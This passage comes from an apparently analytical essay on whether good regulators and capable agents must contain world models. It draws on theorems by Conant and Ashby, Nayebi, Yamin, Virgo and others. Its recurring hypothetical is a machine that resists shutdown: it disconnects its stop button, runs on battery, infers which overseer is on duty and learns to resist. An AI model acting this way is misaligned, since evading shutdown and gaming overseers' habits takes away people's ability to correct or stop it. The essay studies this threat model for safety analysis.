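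*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem first to agents that randomize, which the original excludes, and then to agents that do not see the full state. Agents that randomize can hide more of what they know. One with δ = 0.5 could toss a coin for every choice of light and still meet the standard, so the result for these agents requires δ below one half. Its bounds are also weaker. With 50 tries and δ = 0.1, the possible error rises from 0.075 to 0.12 when P is 0.5, and from 0.015 to 0.049 when P is 0.01. For agents that don't randomize, the paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough, each with only two alternatives, such as one outcome happening several times in a row or failing to happen several times in a row.

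The extension to hidden states seems to have strong implications for overseers. Suppose the machine's goal is to flash the right light and then disconnect the button 50 times while the overseer is worried. The machine can't tell when she is worried, but if it acts at random for long enough, it will disconnect the button on 50 such occasions without knowing which ones they were. It still has to choose the light at the start, and for that it needs to know how often she reconnects the button when worried. Its policy therefore reveals a probability that involves her hidden state.

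The result depends heavily on who sets the goals. Somebody has to define success in terms of her being worried and check whether she was. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need the underlying probabilities. If every state looks the same to the agent, its best policy doesn't depend on those probabilities at all. Acting at random is optimal only because the goals have no deadline, and he notes that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false.

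### Bets about what happens next

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, avoids defining goals over hidden states by using only bets about future observations. After some history of observations and actions, the agent bets on whether a given event will follow a given series of actions. Each bet needs only one run, so the event can be a permanent shutdown.

Suppose the camera shows the same view of the corridor on two mornings. On one, the overseer had found an error in the machine's work the day before, and the chance that she will switch it off by noon is 80%. On the other, the chance is 20%. If the machine's memory is the same on both mornings, it must bet the same way or randomize in the same way. Its average success rate is then 50%, which is 37.5% lower than the best achievable rate of 80%. Nayebi proves a general bound of this kind, so an agent with low enough regret must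 remember the difference between histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

Bets at even odds show only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi constructs two environments that have different probabilities but the same optimal bets. To get a closer estimate, we can offer the agent a choice between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that prefers the event to a 65% lottery but not to a 75% one puts the event's probability at about 70%. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the typical error is at most 0.05. If the agent's choices fall short of optimal by an average of 1%, this bound rises to 0.15.

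Nayebi also strengthens the result for fully observed environments, still assuming that every state is reachable and that the probabilities are fixed. Low average regret is enough, even for agents that randomize, which fits the experiment by Richens and colleagues. The guarantee is weaker in one respect, because Nayebi's bound on the average error never falls below the agent's average regret, however long the goals are. If an agent instead has a fixed δ below 1 on every goal, longer goals can make the error arbitrarily small.

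Another result concerns regimes, which are hidden conditions that change the best bet. For example, the overseer might reach for the button in normal weeks but go straight to the mains during an audit. If an audit reverses the best bet on some event, and such reversals occur often enough in the evaluation, an agent with low regret must have memory that reflects whether an audit is under way.

### Memory for which overseer is on duty

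Yamin and colleagues study a similar problem with actions instead of bets. Each episode takes place entirely in one of several versions of the environment, which they call domains. The agent isn't told which domain it is in and has to work it out from experience.

Suppose one overseer always shuts a machine down with the stop button and another always cuts the mains power, and the machine can't see who is on duty. It has time to disconnect the button or switch to a battery, but not both. The best action depends on the overseer even though the visible situation is the same, so a machine that does nearly as well as possible against both must have different memories when different overseers are on duty. Yamin and colleagues prove this under two conditions: near-optimal behavior must reliably lead to the situation, and the wrong action must be worse by a definite margin. If the machine had time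 for both precautions, one plan would work against both overseers, and the theorem would not require it to distinguish them.

The idea was tested in ForkWorld, a small grid with a corridor that leads to a fork. The "up" and "down" actions work normally in one domain and are swapped in the other. The agent is told which end of the fork it has to reach but not which domain it is in.

| Agent | Success rate |
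|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Memory of some kind (three designs) | 75% to 88% |
| No memory, but given the domain | 100% |

An agent that committed to one direction would succeed half the time. The memoryless agent did worse because it often dithered at the fork or retreated until time ran out.

The researchers then tried to predict the domain from each agent's internal activity. When agents first reached the fork, the predictions were no better than chance, since nothing in the corridor distinguishes the domains. After an agent had entered one arm and come back, the predictions were 97% to 100% accurate for agents with memory and still at chance for the agent without it. A machine in the same position could not identify which of two overseers was on duty until it had detected something they did differently, such as which precaution failed.

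An agent needs more than a memory of the domain to have a model of it. Yamin and colleagues prove that one can also decode the local transition probabilities from memory, but only if the memory is good enough to predict the value of each action for a range of additional goals. In ForkWorld, a decoder used one agent's memory to predict the next position at the fork, and was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position. For the memoryless agent, the decoder did no better than that guess.

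The results relax different assumptions:

| Result | Permanent shutdown | Changing tactics | Hidden intentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Cifuentes | No | No | Yes, if goals refer to the hidden states |
| Nayebi, fully observed | No | No | No |
| Nayebi, partly observed | Yes | Only as hidden regimes | Only as they affect later observations |
| Yamin and colleagues | Yes | Between episodes, not within them | Only if they call for different actions |

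None of them covers an overseer who studies the machine's policy and adapts to it.

### What the recovered numbers describe

Recovery shows that the policy contains information about the environment. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not establish how the agent uses that information, for example whether it plans with it. A machine could choose its light from an enormous table with an entry for every goal. The procedure would extract 0.2 from this table, although the number appears nowhere in it and the machine never makes a prediction. Researchers who probe language models examine internal activity instead, which can also reveal knowledge that a model fails to act on.

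The procedure can also recover false beliefs. If we assume only that the agent acts sensibly according to its own model, accurate or not, the same questions reveal that model. If the machine wrongly believed that the overseer reconnects the button half the time, it would switch from red to green at about 25 instead of 10.

Nayebi proves that even perfectly recovered probabilities do not in general determine the answers to counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose the machine disconnected the button this morning and the overseer cut the power. The probabilities give the chance that she cuts the power on mornings when the machine leaves the button alone, but they don't determine whether she would have cut it this morning if the machine had left the button alone.

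The probabilities also don't include the overseer's reasons. One overseer may reconnect the button because she distrusts the machine, and another because a checklist requires it. If both do it 20% of the time and respond alike to everything else the machine can do, the recovered model is the same for both. The models differ only if the machine can do something that affects the two overseers differently, such as printing a record of its work that reassures only the first. Even then, the machine could learn the probabilities it needs by counting how often each overseer reconnects the button after reading the record.

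## Regulators without an internal model, and models attributed by an observer

The recovery theorems apply to agents that can pursue many goals or cope with many changes. Most regulators have a single job, and some do it without anything one would naturally call a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued this for robots in "Intelligence without Representation" (1991). Robots at the time typically built a map of their surroundings, planned a route and followed it. Brooks instead built his robots in layers that connected sensors to motors without a central map. The lowest layer steered away from nearby objects, the next made the robot wander, and a third sent it toward distant places. If somebody stepped in front of the robot, the lowest layer turned it aside using the latest sensor readings. A robot that can sense the room whenever it needs to has little use for a stored map, which may be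 out of date.

Critics took Brooks to be rejecting internal representations altogether. A later historical review, also titled *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes his reply that he had rejected explicit representations of goals and the representation schemes of traditional AI, but allowed "representations which are partial models of the world".

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had already described simpler machines as thought experiments in his book *Vehicles* (1984). One has a light sensor and a motorized wheel on each side, and light on a sensor slows the wheel on that side. A lamp to the left slows the left wheel more than the right, so the vehicle turns left and drives toward the lamp. It slows as the light gets stronger and stops nearby. If somebody moves the lamp, the vehicle follows it.

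Perceptual control theory, which William Powers set out in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), makes a similar claim about living things. It holds that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to a reference value, and that they need not predict disturbances to do so. For example, a fielder can catch a ball by running so that the direction from himself to the ball stays constant, because a ball that gets closer without changing direction will reach him. He doesn't have to calculate the ball's path, and the same rule works if wind changes that path. One defender of the theory programmed a simulated walking robot that copes with wind and shoves from a simulated hand. Its controller uses the lengths of the robot's own limbs but has no variable for the wind or the hand.

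### The Watt governor

The most famous example in this debate is the governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines to keep the flywheel turning at a constant speed. It works in four steps:

1. The flywheel turns a vertical spindle, which speeds up and slows down with it.
2. Two hinged arms with metal balls on their ends hang from the spindle and swing outward as it turns faster.
3. As the arms rise, a linkage partly closes the steam valve.
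4. With less steam the flywheel slows, the arms drop and the valve opens again.

At a steady speed, the arms settle at an angle θ from the vertical that satisfies

cos θ = g/(ω²l)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second and l is the length of the arms. Arms half a meter long settle at about 44° when the spindle makes 50 revolutions a minute, and at about 60° when it makes 60.

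Suppose a mill worker connects another loom to the engine. The extra load slows the flywheel, the arms fall and more steam flows. The same thing happens if a saboteur presses a plank against the wheel. In both cases the engine settles slightly below its old speed, because the arms must stay lower to hold the valve further open. The cart's controller without a memory left a similar error.

Tim van Gelder (1995) used Watt's governor to argue that a system can regulate without representing anything. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that repeatedly measures the engine's speed, compares it with the desired speed, calculates a correction to the valve and applies it. The computational governor would manipulate symbols for speed and pressure, while Watt's has only moving parts that push on each other.

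The obvious reply is that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. Van Gelder rejected this for four reasons, and Bechtel answered each of them in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998).

Van Gelder's first reason was that standard explanations of the governor never mention representations. Bechtel replied that these explanations describe a representation without using the word. A flywheel's speed can't move a valve directly, so Watt added the arms to convert the speed into a form that the linkage could use. Anyone who didn't understand the governor would need to be told this.

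Van Gelder also argued that a correlation between angle and speed is not enough for representation. Bechtel agreed. He held that a representation also needs a user, a further process that relies on it to stand in for something else, and the valve is that user in the governor.

Van Gelder then denied that arm angle properly correlates with engine speed, because the arms lag behind the engine. If the speed jumps from 50 to 60 revolutions a minute, the arms briefly stay at 44°, the angle for 50. But a representation can be wrong or late. Bechtel borrows an example from the philosopher Ruth Millikan of a radiation alarm that has given only false alarms. It still represents radiation leaks, because people use it to detect them.

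Van Gelder's deepest objection was that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, and that the concept of representation is too simple to describe this relationship. Bechtel saw no reason why a thing could not stand in for something it also helps to change.

Bechtel's argument is stronger, at least for his modest sense of "representation". If someone lifts the arms by hand while the engine is running slowly, the valve closes just as it would if the engine were running too fast, so the valve does depend on the angle to stand in for the speed. But speed is the outcome that the governor regulates, and representing it is very different from having a model of whatever disturbs it. Once the engine has settled, an observer could also work out the load from the angle, because heavier loads leave the arms lower. But the governor would be in the same state whether that load came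 from a loom or a saboteur's plank.

Bechtel himself calls this a very low-level representation. He notes that Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued for higher-level ones in tasks such as long-range planning, where the relevant things are not present to be sensed. A simple example is the water bath that has to start warming before the technician arrives with her ice.

### A machine that finds its own settings

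The governor works only because Watt connected the linkage the right way round. If the valve opened when the arms rose, any increase in speed would let in more steam and speed the engine up further. Some people therefore say the governor contains an implicit model of the engine. Defenders of perceptual control theory answer that the model was in the designer's head, and that people call a model "implicit" when they have failed to find one in the machine.

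In the 1940s Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could find the right direction for itself. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet that moved in response to currents from the others. The positions of the magnets were its essential variables, the quantities it had to keep within limits. Di Paolo (2006) describes two feedback loops in such systems. One is the ordinary interaction between an organism and its surroundings. The other changes the parameters that govern this interaction, but only when an essential variable goes out of bounds.

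The homeostat's second loop moved switches to new random settings. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *HOMEOSTAT*, the machine came to rest only when it reached a behavior that kept the critical variable within limits. An introduction to Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system* compares these random changes to mutations in evolution.

In one run, Ashby connected three units in a loop. A random switch set the link from unit 1 to unit 2, he controlled the link from 2 to 3 by hand, and the link from 3 back to 1 was fixed. When he forced unit 1 down, units 2 and 3 followed, and unit 3 then pushed unit 1 back up, so the loop was stable. He then reversed the link from 2 to 3. The loop now amplified every movement until the magnets went out of range, and the random switch kept changing until the loop was stable again. When Ashby repeated the test, unit 2 moved in the opposite direction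 to unit 1, because the switch had reversed the link between them and so cancelled his reversal.

The machine reached its new setting by discarding settings that failed, and a loose wire with the same effect as Ashby's intervention would have led to the same search. The new setting carries information about the intervention, because it works with the reversed link and would not have worked with the original one. Somebody who saw only the result might therefore think that the machine had worked out what Ashby did.

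In another run, Ashby acted as a trainer. If unit 2 did not move in the opposite direction to unit 1, he forced unit 3 to an extreme position. After two of these punishments, the machine gave the response he wanted and kept giving it in later tests. The mechanism that had undone his earlier interference also produced this response. In both cases, the machine kept the first settings that stopped its essential variables from going out of bounds.

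This way of coping with unforeseen disturbances can be dangerous, because the machine changes its settings only after they have failed. Suppose that one setting in ten is stable, and that each failed setting has a 5% chance of destroying the machine. The machine then has about a 69% chance of surviving until it finds a stable setting. If only one setting in a hundred is stable, the chance falls to about 17%. Ashby's scheme reduces this danger by starting the search before the essential variables reach lethal limits, but that helps only if there is a safe margin between the point where the search starts and those limits. A machine that learned in this way could discover how to defeat an overseer who switched it off each evening and back on each morning, but it could not learn from a first shutdown that was permanent.

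The homeostat also kept no record of settings that had worked before. If Ashby had switched his link back and forth, it would have had to search again each time. A machine that stored the setting suited to each position of the link could have avoided most of this searching.

### Reading beliefs into a regulator

Virgo and colleagues count Braitenberg's vehicles among the apparent counterexamples to the idea that every good regulator is a model. They prove a theorem that covers such machines by changing what it means to have a model. They treat the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that interact in steps. At each step, the agent's state determines its action. The action and the environment's state determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading. That reading and the agent's current state determine the agent's next state. The agent need not observe the whole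 environment.

An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state are good. A *regulating set* is a non-empty collection of good combinations that the two machines never leave once they are in it. The agent is a good regulator if at least one such set exists. Because the observer judges combinations, the definition covers both a thermostat that regulates a room and an animal that regulates its own temperature.

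Suppose one of two overseers is permanently on duty. The first presses a machine's stop button every day at noon, and the second cuts the mains power. The machine can protect itself by disconnecting the button, running on a battery, or both. It starts with both protections. At noon it detects which attempt was made, and from then on it keeps only the protection it needs. A combination is good if that day's attempt to stop the machine fails.

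| Machine's state | Protection | Overseer in the regulating set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Either |
| 2 | Button disconnected | The one who presses the button |
| 3 | Battery | The one who cuts the power |

The table contains four combinations, since state 1 can occur with either overseer. These combinations form a regulating set. From state 1, the machine moves to state 2 if the first overseer is on duty or to state 3 if the second is, and then stays there.

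Virgo and colleagues interpret the last column as the machine's beliefs. They take an agent in a given state to believe that the environment is in one of the states that the regulating set pairs with that agent state. On this reading, the machine in state 1 believes that either overseer could be on duty, and in state 2 it is certain that the first one is. Like the beliefs that Baltieri and colleagues attribute to a controller, these have no probabilities attached.

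The interpretation is valid only if the agent's beliefs are consistent, meaning that they always change as a reasonable person's could. Such a person starts with only the belief attributed to the agent, takes the agent's action, sees its sensor reading, and works out every state the environment could now be in. She may forget some of what she has learned and so consider extra possibilities, but she may not rule out any possibility that the evidence leaves open.

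According to the theorem, regulation and consistent belief are two descriptions of the same thing. The proof starts with a regulating set, any agent state, and any environment state that the agent in that state "believes" possible. By the definition of the beliefs, this pair of states is in the set. The next pair must be in the set too, because the machines never leave it. So the agent's new belief includes the environment's new state. Since this holds for every environment state in the old belief, the new belief includes every state that could follow from the old ones.

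The proof also works in reverse. Suppose the beliefs are consistent and the two machines start in any combination of states in the collection from which we read those beliefs. The agent then "believes" that the environment's actual state is possible. A consistent update can't rule out what actually happens next, so the new belief includes the environment's new state. The new combination is therefore also in the collection, and the two machines never leave it.

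It is also part of the theorem that the collection is non-empty exactly when the agent has at least one state with a possible belief. The collection contains only good combinations exactly when, in every state, every possibility the agent "believes" in is good. A good regulator is therefore an agent that we can consistently interpret as believing that its goal is met and acting to keep it met.

### The doorstop and the detective

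Virgo and colleagues apply the theorem to a doorstop holding a door open. The doorstop has only one state, so the belief they attribute to it never changes. It "believes" that the door and its surroundings are in one of the states in the regulating set and will stay in that set. The environment and the set may both be very complicated, but that complexity doesn't depend on anything that happens inside the doorstop. They call this a trivial interpretation and see little reason to take it seriously.

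Their contrasting example is a detective who looks for clues and questions witnesses until only one suspect is left. Each discovery changes the detective's internal state, which narrows the attributed belief. Here they expect the interpretation to reflect what the detective really knows.

The machine with three states infers which of two overseers it is under. A machine that kept both protections on permanently would not need to make this inference. Both machines would keep running every day under either overseer, so the theorem applies to both.

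An observer can also use the theorem to attribute a specific belief to a machine that contains no such belief. Suppose a machine has no battery or sensor, and its button was disconnected at the factory. It keeps running as long as the first overseer is on duty, but the second overseer would stop it at noon if she took over. The machine therefore has a regulating set with one combination and counts as a good regulator. Under the theorem's interpretation, it is certain every day that the first overseer is on duty. This belief comes entirely from the observer's choice of regulating set.

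### What the observer supplies

This version of "every good regulator has a model" holds without the assumptions about simplicity or full observation that earlier theorems needed. It can cover every regulator because the observer supplies so much of the model. The observer decides where the agent ends and the environment begins, what counts as good, and which regulating set to use. The model describes how the environment changes using the environment's own dynamics, which the observer must already know. The agent need not contain a copy of these dynamics.

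Other choices by the observer would lead to other beliefs. For the machine with three states, the combination of state 2 and the first overseer is a regulating set by itself. If the observer chooses that set, state 1 no longer has any possible belief. The observer can also choose an environment other than the real one. If the machine would regulate successfully too in a room where a timer presses the button or cuts the power, the theorem equally allows the observer to interpret it as having a model of the timer.

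Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, introduced interpretations of this kind for beliefs with probabilities. In one example, a machine receives two kinds of input and stores only the difference between their counts. They interpret it as inferring which of two biased coins is producing the inputs. Suppose it has counted three more heads than tails and the coins were equally likely at the start. If the first coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and the second one-third, the interpretation gives the machine 89% confidence in the first coin. If the chances are 60% and 40%, the same state corresponds to only 77% confidence, and nothing in the machine's workings favors either interpretation.

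The observer's freedom has limits. An observer can interpret the machine with three states as finding out who is on duty, but can't interpret a machine that never changes state that way. Virgo and colleagues say that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of a system's dynamics. A rich interpretation therefore reveals something about the machine. But the theorem guarantees only that some interpretation exists, and that interpretation may be as empty as the doorstop's, so the theorem alone can't show that anything inside the machine represents its environment.

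Conant and Ashby concluded that making a model is a necessary part of designing a regulator. Virgo and colleagues don't draw this conclusion from their theorem, since a designer may need only a doorstop. Their theorem is also limited to regulators that never fail after a suitable start. It doesn't cover a machine that its overseer stops once a year, unless the observer counts being stopped as a good outcome. Virgo and colleagues say that it isn't obvious how to extend the result to systems that involve chance.

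### Models that an agent uses

As an initial suggestion, Thobani proposes that a model must make predictions about variables in the target system that an agent can use. The agent can be the controller itself or a person. This requirement would exclude cases like the doorstop. On this view, models are one kind of representation.

The governor's arms meet part of this requirement, since the valve uses their angle. But Thobani also wants a model to work offline, without information from its target, which the bicycle's spring could not do. He does not insist on complete independence, which would exclude any controller that responds to errors, and he thinks a weaker degree may be enough. If we uncouple the governor's spindle from the flywheel, the arms drop whatever the engine is doing, so the governor appears to have a representation but not a model.

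Thobani uses the rock on the beach to argue against repairing the control theorists' definition with an extra condition. He also argues that psychologists and neuroscientists cite the theorems without checking any such condition, and that they would have to show it holds for the brain before they could use the repaired version.

Thobani also expects resistance from enactivists, who explain cognition through an organism's activity in its surroundings rather than through internal representations. Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, for example, locate the model in the controller's dynamics, including its actions. Thobani answers that enactivists will need some other way to keep their notion of a model from becoming trivial. He adds that many people believe in internal models because a model would let an organism consider the consequences of an action without performing it. It is hard to see how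 a model that consists of the organism's actions could do this.

Thobani's requirement suggests a way to inspect the three-state machine, though he does not propose an experiment. The inspector would first record which state goes with which overseer, then keep to that list. If she could choose the list afterwards, she could make almost any changing object fit, including the rock.

She would then force the machine into state 3 while the first overseer was on duty. If the state controls the machine's protection, the machine will run on its battery, leave the button connected and be stopped at noon. This failure would be evidence that the machine's success on other days depended on its state matching the overseer. She couldn't run this test on the machine from the factory, which has no state to change.

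Next she could disconnect the sensor. A machine in state 2 would keep its button disconnected, which is the right action as long as the first overseer stays. It therefore retains information after the observation ends, much like the memory in the cart's controller. In a stricter test, the overseers would trade places every Monday. With the sensor disconnected, a machine would have to predict the trade to change its protection on Mondays, which the three-state machine could not do.

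## From modeling a disturbance to modeling the person who causes it

The three-state machine keeps a different state for each overseer, but it would keep the same states for two timers with the same habits. To get from success at resisting people to a model of people, one needs a further argument, and the good regulator theorem seems to supply it:

1. An AI system that reliably counters human intervention is a good regulator.
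2. A good regulator contains a model of what it regulates.
3. What such a system regulates includes the people who intervene.
4. Therefore, it contains a model of those people.

Frith and Metzinger made an inference of this kind about human societies in *What's the Use of Consciousness?* (2016). They propose that people feel the painful emotion of regret when they use the group's methods of control on themselves, through self-punishment and self-blame. In their view, a society regulates itself through its many members, and they cite Conant and Ashby for the claim that every good regulator of a social system must be a model of that system. They add that in a person capable of regret, the model of the group has become part of the person's model of herself.

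An individual who reliably avoids punishment is likewise regulating how her group treats her, but the theorem gives no reason to think that she contains a model of the group's preferences, though she may. A child may never get into trouble, for example, because of just two fixed habits, leaving other people's belongings alone and keeping quiet at dinner. Frith and Metzinger also have evidence that doesn't depend on the theorem, such as experiments in which the regret that people expect to feel affects what they choose.

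### Reliability, optimality and the word "model"

The 1970 theorem is about optimal regulators, while the first premise is only about reliable ones. Suppose an overseer uses the stop button in 99 attempts out of 100 and cuts the mains power in the other. If somebody disconnected the button at the factory, the machine defeats 99% of her attempts. If it also has a battery that could keep it running but never switches it on, it isn't optimal and the theorem doesn't apply to it. Its success rate also depends as much on her as on the machine. If she began to cut the mains power half the time, the same machine would defeat only 50% of her attempts.

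Some later theorems apply to agents that sometimes fail, but only if those agents do fairly well at many different goals or bets. A machine built only to stay switched on could resist interference very reliably and still fail at nearly all of those goals or bets.

The second premise holds only for particular meanings of "model", which range from a mapping to a stored posterior, and only under conditions specific to each meaning. The argument must use one meaning throughout, because proving that a machine embodies a mapping doesn't show that it has beliefs about what its overseer wants.

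### The act and the reasons behind it

The third premise is loosely true, because a full description of what the machine faces would include people and their reasons for acting. But if those reasons affect the outcome only through an act that the machine can observe in time, it can ignore the reasons without doing any worse.

Suppose the overseer is worried about the machine on half of all days and wants to save electricity on the other half. She presses the stop button on 60% of the days when she is worried and on 20% of the others. The machine loses 1 point if it is switched off and 0.3 points if it disconnects the button for the day. How well it can do depends on the information it has when it decides whether to disconnect the button.

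| What the machine knows | Best policy | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the overall frequencies | Always disconnect | 0.30 |
| Her reason | Disconnect when she is worried | 0.25 |
| Whether her hand is on the button | Disconnect when it is | 0.12 |
| Her hand and her reason | Disconnect when her hand is on the button | 0.12 |

Her reason is worth 0.05 a day to a machine that can't see her hand, and nothing to a machine that can.

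The general condition is a conditional independence. Let W be the overseer's aims and beliefs, X what the machine observes before it has to respond, R its response and Z the outcome. Her aims and beliefs add nothing if

p(z | x, r, w) = p(z | x, r)

for all values of the four variables. In words, anyone who already knows what the machine observed and how it responded would not change the probabilities of the outcomes on learning what she wanted or believed. The expected utility of a response r to an observation x is then

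Σ u(z) p(z | x, r)

where u(z) is the value of the outcome to the machine. Since w doesn't appear in this sum, the response that maximizes it is the same whatever she had in mind.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) test whether an observation is useless for a decision by using a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. The observation is useless if the other observations, together with the decision itself, block every path from it to the utilities that the decision can affect. They also prove that no test based on the diagram alone can do better, because whenever this one fails to rule out an observation, some probabilities consistent with the diagram would make that observation useful.

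Their main example is a university that predicts applicants' grades. In the example, race affects an applicant's grade only by affecting which high school they attended. If the predictor already uses the school as an input, adding race would not improve its predictions. But its predictions still respond to race, because an applicant of a different race might have gone to a different school and received a different prediction.

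The machine's actions reflect the overseer's worry, just as the clicks of the dial reflected her eight worries. She is worried on 75% of the days when the machine detects her hand and disconnects the button. To find out whether the machine detects her worry or only her hand, an inspector would have to vary her mood while keeping her hand in the same place, and see whether the machine's action changed.

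### When the machine has to act first

If the machine must decide overnight, before it can see her hand, the conditional independence fails. Knowing her reason then improves its forecast and lowers its loss from 0.30 to 0.25. But any other clue that predicted her behavior as accurately would work equally well. If she were worried on the day after each of the machine's errors and on no other days, a log of those errors would be as useful as knowing her mood.

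Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, prove that, in general, an agent can find an exact best response to other agents using a smaller model that includes only its own part of the problem and the *influence* on that part. The influence describes how the other agents, and everything else outside that part, affect it. For example, a waiter needs to know how long the food will take, but may not need to know how the cook prepares it. In another example, two robots search a house for a lost object. The first robot needs to know how likely the second is to find the object at each step, given what the first has seen and done so far, but not which route the second will take.

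This result applies when the other agents' policies are fixed, and Oliehoek and colleagues assume that the full model is known in advance. Somebody therefore has to work out the cook's influence. A designer could do this, perhaps starting from a detailed model of the cook, or the waiter could estimate it by timing a few dozen meals.

Aims and beliefs can still be a convenient way to represent a policy. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2011) allows an agent to have two kinds of model of another agent. *Subintentional* models are relatively simple, while *intentional* models represent the other agent as rational, with its own beliefs and rewards. But the distinction matters only if the models make different predictions. According to *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (2014), an agent can merge all its models of another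 agent that predict the same behavior without changing its own solution.

A complete table of the overseer's behavior would therefore make her aims and beliefs redundant. But such a table could be very large. If she takes account of ten yes-or-no signals, it has 1,024 rows, and a machine that learned by counting would have to see each situation several times. A machine that hypothesized that she switches it off whenever it costs more than its work is worth could fill in the whole table at once, including situations that have never come up. This efficiency is a good reason to expect a capable machine with varied experience to represent people's aims, but it doesn't prove that resisting people requires doing so.

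Modeling the person who interferes is most useful when the interference can't be undone. A thermostat can wait for the water to cool because it can warm the water again, but a machine that waits for a permanent shutdown can't respond to it. Its own records won't help it forecast one either, since a machine that is still running has never been permanently shut down. Three hundred days without a permanent shutdown are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a risk of 1% a day, which would mean a 97% chance of one in the next year. To narrow this down, the machine would need another source of information, such as what has happened to similar machines or what the overseer is trying to achieve.

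### A goalkeeper facing penalties

People can also react to what the regulator does, so its best response depends on their reaction. In a soccer penalty kick, for example, Palacios-Huerta (2003) notes in *Professionals Play Minimax* that the ball reaches the goal line in about 0.3 seconds, which is less time than a goalkeeper needs to react and move. The goalkeeper and the kicker therefore have to choose their sides at the same moment.

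Consider a simplified version in which the goalkeeper makes a save exactly when he dives to the side the kicker has chosen. If the kicker goes left with probability p and the goalkeeper tosses a coin, the chance of a save is

0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

This holds for every kicker, including one who knows that the goalkeeper is tossing a coin. No other strategy guarantees the goalkeeper a better result, so game theorists call tossing a coin a *minimax* strategy. The goalkeeper doesn't need to know anything about the kicker to use it.

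The goalkeeper can do better if he knows that this kicker goes left 70% of the time. By always diving left, he saves 70% of the shots. His dives carry no information about any particular kick, even though he uses knowledge of the kicker to choose them. Once the kicker notices the pattern and starts going right every time, the goalkeeper saves none of the shots.

Real penalties are less symmetrical. Palacios-Huerta collected 1,417 from professional games, mostly in Spain, Italy and England. The scoring rates below are for right-footed kickers who aimed to one side, with left and right as the goalkeeper sees them.

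| | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick to the left | 50.0% | 93.8% |
| Kick to the right | 97.6% | 73.2% |

With these rates, a goalkeeper who dives left on 30% of kicks and right on 70% concedes a goal about 81% of the time, whichever side the kicker chooses. To find this 30/70 split, he needs the four scoring rates, which describe how hard different shots are to save and how often kickers miss, not what a particular kicker is planning.

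Palacios-Huerta found that the professionals played much as the theory predicts. A player's success rate was statistically the same for each side he chose, and his choices did not depend on earlier kicks. In laboratory experiments, people who try to be random usually switch between options too often. A goalkeeper might exploit that habit in a kicker, but he gains nothing by studying one who mixes his shots correctly, because every dive does equally well.

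A machine would be in a similar position if its overseer could try to shut it down by either pressing its button or cutting the mains, and it could guard against only one of these overnight, by disconnecting the button or switching to a battery. By tossing a coin, it could guarantee defeating half of her attempts on average, whoever she was, but hardly anyone would call it reliable. If she tossed a coin too and the machine still defeated 70% of her attempts over many nights, it would have to be getting information about her choices.

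### Learning against an opponent

A regulator can also start with no knowledge of its opponent and adjust as it goes. The best-known method, Hedge, gives each action a weight and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by e^(−ηℓ), where ℓ is the loss (between 0 and 1) that the action would have brought, and η is a small number called the learning rate.

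For this method, regret is the learner's total expected loss minus the total loss of the best single action, chosen with hindsight. *MetaCURL* (2024) gives a standard bound on it. With N actions, T rounds and η = √(8 ln N / T),

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2)

Methods whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds are called no-regret methods, because their regret per round shrinks toward zero.

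Suppose the goalkeeper in the simplified game faces 10,000 kicks. The learning rate is then about 0.024, so a side loses 2.3% of its weight each time it is wrong. He dives left 70% of the time once left kicks outnumber right kicks by 36, and 99% of the time once they lead by 195. The bound is about 59 kicks, so if the kicker goes left 7,000 times, always diving left would save 7,000 shots and Hedge saves at least 6,941 on average.

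The bound holds for every sequence of kicks, even if the kicker knows the odds of each dive before choosing. If the goalkeeper doesn't know in advance how many kicks there will be, he can lower the learning rate as he goes. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) gives a bound of √(T ln N) for this case, or about 83 for 10,000 kicks. With a fixed rate, the goalkeeper has to remember only one number, the lead of left over right, which may be the smallest memory that would still let him learn from his opponent.

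The guarantee only compares Hedge with diving to the same side every time. If the kicker strictly alternates between left and right, always diving to one side saves no more than 5,000 shots. Hedge saves about 4,971, which satisfies the guarantee, although a goalkeeper who noticed the pattern could have saved nearly every shot.

Another limit matters more for overseers. As *Learning and Collusion in Multi-unit Auctions* (2023) defines it, regret compares the learner with a fixed action on the losses that actually occurred. It doesn't consider how the opponent would have behaved if the learner had acted differently. Suppose a machine can resist or comply each day, and its overseer is suspicious on any day that follows resistance and trusting otherwise. The machine's losses are:

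| | She is trusting | She is suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| It resists | 0 | 0.5 |
| It complies | 0.1 | 0.9 |

On any given day, the machine loses less by resisting than by complying, so Hedge learns to resist. She stays suspicious, and over 10,000 days the machine loses nearly 5,000. Its regret is close to zero, because it would have lost even more by complying on those same days. Yet a machine that had complied from the start would have kept her trust and lost about 1,000. To discover this, a machine has to represent how its action today affects what she does tomorrow. It could do so by recording what follows resistance and what follows compliance, without representing why she becomes suspicious.

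A bound on total loss also helps little when a single loss can be final. A goalkeeper can tolerate 59 extra goals in 10,000 kicks, but a machine that its overseer shuts down for good after one mistake doesn't get to play the remaining rounds.

### Concealment

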